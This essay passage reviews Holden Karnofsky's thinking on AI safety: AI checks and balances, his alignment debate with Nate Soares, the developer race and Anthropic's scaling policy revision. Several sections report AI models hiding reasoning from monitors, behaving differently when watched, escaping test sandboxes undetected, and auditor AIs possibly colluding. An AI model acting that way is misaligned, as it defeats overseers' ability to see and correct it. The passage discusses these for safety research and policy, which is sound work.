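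He gave no probability for this hope. He guessed that people would eventually be able to build very powerful AIs whose limits made them relatively safe, but that AIs without limits would end up more powerful still. Limited AIs would therefore have to provide extra time, mainly by doing alignment research, but they could probably do research on more capable AI just as well. Developers would have to keep using them for safety work until they could make the stronger systems safe.

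So far the industry has mostly done the opposite, building general agents and training them partly on tasks where only the result counts. In March 2023 Karnofsky was somewhat reassured that the most capable models had undergone only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, though he guessed this would change. Developers do restrict what agents can reach, for instance by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems, but this doesn't change the agents' aims.

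### AI checks and balances

Karnofsky also hoped to have AIs supervise one another. The child could ask the applicants to criticize each other and then check only the basic facts. Developers would reward an auditor AI for showing that a highly rated answer was misleading, so its incentives would differ from those of the AI it audited. If the two AIs were similar, the audited AI would have to fool something like a copy of itself, which might be harder to learn than fooling a person.

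His example was computer security, where an AI with a hidden aim might notice a software weakness and keep quiet until it could use it. An AI that developers reward only for finding and patching weaknesses has much less reason to wait, and even less if several such AIs compete to find what the others missed.

The scheme fails if the AIs side with each other against people. Karnofsky suggested making the AIs different enough that this would be difficult, including some that are weaker but safer. The scheme also fails if their arguments become too hard for humans to judge. If one adult tells the child that another is lying, and the second denies it, the child may be no better off. He gave no odds for this hope either.

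Developers have adopted this hope more clearly than the other two. AISI says it is typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

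The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

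AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of its test runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused as often in that sandbox as it did overall, it escaped undetected in about one in six runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

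Karnofsky worried mainly that the auditors would conspire with the AIs they audited. These results concern a simpler problem, that even an honest auditor has less evidence to work with. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Greater difficulty in monitoring would make any improvement in safety harder to confirm.

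### Odds, speed and luck

In 2022 Karnofsky would not say how the hopes and dangers balanced out. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

Karnofsky was most afraid that things would get too strange too fast. AIs might come to coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, or reason with concepts that no human could learn in centuries of study. Methods that had worked on human-like AIs could then fail without anyone noticing, because an AI that had stopped being honest would look the same as before. This might happen because AI development made a sudden jump, or because early successes encouraged people to keep building more capable systems until the methods stopped working, but he thought the most likely cause was that people would choose to hurry.

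In March 2023 Karnofsky argued that humanity might still avoid an AI takeover, partly by luck. He put the chance above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. He suggested that a model that has read a lot of human writing might already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for. A little reinforcement learning might be enough to make it act on that concept, particularly if basic audits made cheating a poor strategy. Companies might also test their systems aggressively for their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. He compared such efforts to a mosquito net with holes, which may still protect the person under it from malaria.

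Karnofsky considered the objections that AI might outgrow its supervisors very quickly, that human-level ability might be hard to get without ambitious aims, and that a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely. But if the three were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only about a 22% chance that all were wrong. That is consistent with his claim of more than 10%, but also with considerable pessimism.

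### The disagreement with Nate Soares

Soares, one of those pessimists, told Karnofsky in late 2022 that drafts of the Cold Takes posts left out a key difficulty of alignment. They argued about it at length, and Karnofsky wrote up the exchange, with Soares's review, as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues things that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and does not reliably avoid actions that anyone would recognize as terrible, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that pushing AIs toward ever more impressive results would probably produce such a system. They disagreed about whether some gentler training could yield an AI capable of original alignment research without making it dangerous along the way. Soares was about 85% confident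 that, by default, it could not. Karnofsky thought the danger was real but much less likely, although he could imagine reaching 70% after a lot more thought.

They imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It would first learn to predict text, then go through about ten rounds of reinforcement learning aimed at making it act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. Both men thought that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky reasoned that if this procedure had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, more realistic methods might work too, with some luck. If the chance was 10% or less, he thought people would need a big advance in interpretability, checks and balances or training itself.

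Soares expected the imitation to go wrong where the research became original. Much of what Alice does is routine, and the model can predict it from shallow patterns, such as her moving on to another neuron in a network when she finishes examining one. Those patterns no longer help once she has examined them all and has to decide what they mean. The model can then produce text that merely sounds like Alice, which makes it useless, or it can learn the habits she relies on, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, gaining more general knowledge and removing obstacles.

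Such habits are everywhere in human writing and work for almost any goal. Alice's decency is harder to learn because little of the training text tests it. Even if she secretly wanted to conquer the world, she would not murder people for their money, since that would be a bad plan. The model could therefore be quite wrong about her values and still predict her behavior well. In unfamiliar situations, a flaw in the model's problem-solving would hold up its progress and get corrected, but nothing would correct a flaw in its restraint.

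Karnofsky replied that an AI might learn to avoid egregious acts with a realistic amount of training. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while remaining dumb in many ways and never seriously questioning its own goals. When he asked why Soares was so confident, Soares described an imagined game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other finds training data that would have prevented it. Soares had played it against himself and kept winning, though he suspected this was a frustrating answer. The game is weak evidence for 85%, but Karnofsky was relying partly on his own sense of how creative work happens, which is not much stronger evidence.

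Readers were divided too. One commenter on the *Discussion with Nate Soares* gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares did, but still called Karnofsky's example of training "pretty doomed". A later reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case and worried that Karnofsky was relying on the imitation of Alice being bad. A very good imitation would copy whatever Alice might do with unlimited power, which plenty of people would abuse, while a poor one might be useless for research, and there may be no safe range between the two.

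Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributors to alignment papers as good as the weaker ones on a list of respected work. Karnofsky said he should change his own if AIs were often lead authors of research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful that the evidence would be clear, because he considered much existing alignment research hopeless and expected to dispute which work counted.

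AI has since helped solve long-open problems in mathematics, so the general standard Karnofsky set for himself is no longer far off. The test now depends on whether alignment research of similar quality follows, and heavier reinforcement learning has already made the models somewhat different from the ones he had in mind. For Soares to change his mind, Karnofsky added the condition that everyone is still alive. That would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a dangerous AI that was not yet powerful enough to defeat humanity would also leave everyone alive.

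## The race between developers, and his advice to companies and readers

A developer that learned to make its own AI safe would still have rivals that had not. In *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022), Karnofsky asked what a developer should do if it may be about to build extremely powerful AI, a question he called the deployment problem. Hurrying could cause a global catastrophe, but waiting could let someone less careful release a dangerous system first. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which any mine could endanger all the racers.

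The problem has three premises: transformative AI could arrive this century, it could be misaligned unless developers put in significant extra work, and tests may not reveal whether it is misaligned. Karnofsky divided companies and governments into cautious ones, which take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, which don't. He hoped the cautious ones would always have enough combined power to contain the others, by keeping them from deploying misaligned AI or keeping that AI from causing a catastrophe. Since this might well take powerful AI, he did not think the cautious ones could simply refuse to build any.

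He listed six kinds of action for them:

- Alignment: put far more work into making AI safe than selling it requires.
- Threat assessment: look for signs of danger and demonstrate them to others, for instance by deliberately training a weak AI to deceive.
- Avoiding races: strike deals with rivals who would also prefer to go slowly, from sharing safety research to merging.
- Selective information sharing: publish safety techniques widely, but keep secret a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy.
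- Global monitoring: have governments find dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them.
- Defensive deployment: release AI promptly once it is safe enough, so that it can, for example, patch software before a dangerous AI breaks in.

Commercial incentives encourage little of this. A deal between rivals could break antitrust law, and few businesses need security that would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Karnofsky expected the race to be nerve-wracking even if safety took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip it. If ten developers were each 90% likely to make the effort, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35%. He therefore thought containment was necessary, meaning that careful developers must be strong enough to stop a careless one or limit the damage it causes.

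In Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky gave a shorter list of four remedies. The first is alignment research, which would only have to solve the problem for long enough that early safe AIs could take over much of the work. The second is standards and monitoring. Companies would promise not to release AI they could not show to be safe, employees and investors would press newer companies to do the same, and governments would eventually turn the promises into laws and treaties. He wanted this more to change incentives than to buy time, since a company that has to prove its AI safe before selling it has a commercial reason to do the safety work. The third is a company that is both careful and successful. It could warn the world about dangers it found in its own systems, lobby for regulation, or offer rivals a share of its profits in return for some control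 over what they release. The fourth is security, because someone who steals an AI's weights can use it without the owner's precautions.

The third remedy is in tension with the others because a company has to help advance AI to stay among the leaders. Karnofsky compared the company's position to walking a tightrope.

### Advice to AI companies

In February 2023, in Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, he wanted companies to create less hype, in addition to working on safety research, standards and security. He thought the world would be better off if transformative AI took longer, so he preferred that companies put out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. Some people said it was too late for restraint. He answered that media attention fades quickly and that investment still had plenty of room to grow. Others argued that hype helps the public see what is coming.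 He replied that the public mostly learns that AI is powerful, and then wants its own side to build it first.

Most of his other advice was meant to prepare companies for situations in which the safe choice would cost them a lot of money. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous system. Karnofsky therefore favored public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh other interests, and companies controlled by a nonprofit, citing OpenAI as an example. He wanted companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, when they would go to the government, and what they would do with AI that could do most human work. He also wanted them to choose investors and employees who would accept such decisions, since nobody would want to announce one to staff worried about the value of their shares.

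He also suggested that companies make commitments, public or internal, about how they would handle these situations. He thought these should generally be non-binding, because nobody can foresee the future well enough to write good binding ones. A non-binding commitment could still make a company more likely to do the right thing when it had a financial incentive not to.

Karnofsky was less impressed by some popular measures. He thought that stopping models from producing pornography or misleading text might be worthwhile but did little about the risks he had in mind. He also doubted that releasing models openly helped, because it could add to the hype and make standards harder to enforce. He was harsher on this point in the LessWrong copy of the post than in the Cold Takes copy, calling open release mostly negative, or neutral at best. He thought companies should generally not try to get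 governments to pay more attention to AI. When a company presented a decision as good for humanity, he liked to ask whether the wish to sell a product would explain the decision equally well.

### Objections to the advice

In a footnote to the minefield post, Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a company should release a system when holding it back is riskier than releasing it, but he expected companies to be biased toward thinking their own AI safer than their rivals'. Better governance might reduce this bias, though people inside the company would still make the judgment.

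He was no more definite about when an AI company should stop. In the July 2025 interview published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him what would make one halt. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said no particular level of capability would decide it. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he merely could not rule this out, which he expects to be the case for a long time, he would ask what stopping would achieve. His decision would then depend on whether he expected other companies and governments to take alarm or just laugh and carry on.

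One reader of the February post proposed that the companies shut down their AI research, and that the public treat the work as shameful until they did. Karnofsky answered that he would consider any path to slowing AI reliably and worldwide. But he thought partial success would be worse than none if it slowed the more careful companies but not the others.

Another reader, Sam Ward, objected to the advice about governments in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky (2023), *What AI companies can do today to help*. He argued that governments have at least some incentive to protect the public, while corporations from the East India Company to the tobacco firms have ignored the harm they did to others. Karnofsky saw some truth in this but thought premature government involvement also had big downsides. They disagreed partly about timing, since Karnofsky's own plan relied on governments to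 enforce standards eventually. In 2025 he told Wiblin that he saw no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

He still thought companies were easier to influence. At Open Philanthropy he had watched campaigners ask food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A handful of protesters could win a pledge, and he estimated later compliance at around half, perhaps more. The campaigns worked because the change was cheap, so he now looks for safety measures that cost a company little.

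### His ties to the companies

Karnofsky disclosed in the February post that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, and after ChatGPT came out, one reader asked him what the funder's involvement had done for AI safety. In 2025, when Wiblin brought up OpenAI's unkept promises, Karnofsky said he had opinions but did not want to give them.

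By then he worked at Anthropic. Wiblin suggested that the family's stake was worth tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds. Karnofsky called the concern about bias completely legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money, but that he did not expect anyone to believe this and that people should not simply trust him. That was candid, but his later argument that Anthropic should stay at the front of the race still aligns with his financial interest, so it needs stronger evidence than his word.

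### Conditional pauses

In October 2023 Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, the world would now pause general improvements to AI and the building of more hardware for training it. The pause might last for decades, with interruptions. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%, and thought no realistic effort could have adequate protections ready if it came that soon.

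But he was unsure whether to campaign for a pause, because the campaign might achieve only a partial one. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. An executive order seemed bad to him if enforcement was patchy, it had no effect on hardware, and the next president would probably cancel it. After it ended, progress could resume faster than before, and the pause's supporters could seem to have raised a false alarm.

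Karnofsky preferred to start with responsible scaling policies, which he had helped develop that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities. In such a policy, a company says that if its AI gains a certain dangerous ability, it will have certain protections in place, and will delay the AI if necessary. People who consider the danger far-fetched can agree to this because they don't expect AI to gain that ability for a long time. Karnofsky hoped the policies would build support for regulation, which he expected to be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. One commenter found Karnofsky's views so close to those of people who wanted an immediate pause that he wondered how much the conflicts of interest explained the difference.

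### Anthropic's policy and its revision

Anthropic adopted the first of these policies in September 2023. Karnofsky began advising the company on it about a year later and joined full time in January 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, he led development of the version released on 24 February 2026.

The old policy had some clear successes. Karnofsky told Wiblin that Anthropic's security team got more staff after saying it could not otherwise meet the policy. The company also built filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes it would not have made them so robust without the policy. Anthropic (2026) adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks.

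The conditions were harder to apply than anyone had expected. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. The policy's later stages seemed to require protection against the most capable state hackers, and the research organization RAND considers such protection impossible at present. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without a pause, perhaps one lasting years. He also felt enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a risk threshold, since admitting that it had could badly damage the company, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

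The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the implied promise that Anthropic would pause even if its rivals did not. Instead, the company publishes a list of safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had given up a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replied to such criticism that METR's original proposal let a company continue if its competitors did, and that nobody had designed the policies mainly to make one company pause alone. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. One critic on LessWrong recalled employees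 telling him more than a dozen times that it had.

Karnofsky's position is consistent with his February 2023 advice that commitments should generally be non-binding. Anthropic now describes its targets in nearly the same words, as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". But in 2022 he had argued that people inside a company would find it hard to release a dangerous system once the company had promised not to. Anthropic rewrote its promise before this could be tested. So far the policy has led to protections the company could afford, and there is little evidence that it could have led the company to accept an expensive delay.

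His view of the race had also changed. In the minefield post he described two companies that would both love to slow down but were speeding up only because they feared each other. In 2025 he told Wiblin that this explained almost nothing about AI, because too many of the competitors don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He thought progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field. In that situation, it makes little sense for a company to promise to pause on its own. Deals between rivals also make little sense unless governments can bind the companies that don't want a deal.

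### Pausing alone and outside review

When he defended the new policy, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading company pause or slow down significantly on its own. He still thought stopping alone could someday be the right choice, but at the time he had set out the circumstances that would justify it only in a private document. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that a company that stopped would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

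He also argued that a proposal to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the leader, so a company that wants everyone to slow down may do better to stay ahead. But the same reasoning can justify racing for as long as the company is ahead, and unless the company publishes its conditions for stopping, outsiders cannot tell when the reasoning no longer applies.

In 2022 Karnofsky sketched a path from company promises to government rules, and that path has led to laws that make developers publish their safety frameworks. In early 2026, however, he saw no regulation close to requiring a pause or specific and demanding protections. Anthropic wrote at the same time that governments had moved slowly on safety and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.

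Outside review could make up for some of this. Under the new policy, independent experts would examine Anthropic's risk reports, with few or no redactions, and publicly assess them. The policy requires this only once the company's models reach a very high level of ability, though trials had already begun. Karnofsky said the requirement takes effect so late partly because suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the reports.

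### Advice to individuals

Karnofsky thought almost anyone could help by explaining the risks, but that this was easy to do badly. In the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he imagined someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be immensely powerful and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to grasp, but misses the second and tries to help the right country or company build AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen several times.

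He therefore thought it risky to tell people only that AI is powerful and coming soon, or to call it dangerous without explaining how. He wanted people to understand that misaligned AI threatens whoever builds it, that reassuring tests can mislead, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it. He trusted viral posts less than repeated conversations with people who know the speaker.

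He expected most people to do more good through their jobs than in other ways. His February 2023 list of helpful jobs included work in alignment research, information security, government, politics and forecasting. He thought one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment. He considered other jobs at AI companies debatable because they could speed up dangerous work. He advised readers to wait and build skills instead of rushing into a job that suited them poorly.

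Developing safety standards was then work for people who needed almost no guidance, but by January 2024 there were ordinary jobs in it. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, Karnofsky pointed readers to the UK AI Safety Institute (now AISI), METR, policy fellowships in Washington and three AI companies. Many of the jobs involved testing models for dangerous abilities, and software engineers could apply without a background in AI.

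In the 2025 interview, he said he had once expected little from alignment research but now wanted to put many more people and much more money into it, because researchers could train a deceptive model, try a remedy and see whether it worked. He thought slightly too many people were going into federal policy. He recommended that people choosing between similarly promising jobs take the one where they would do their best work. He also suggested that eight or nine out of ten talented people focused on safety should join the most responsible company they could find, and the rest should join a more reckless one that might need them more. He considers his employer, Anthropic, a leader on safety, so this advice also favors it.
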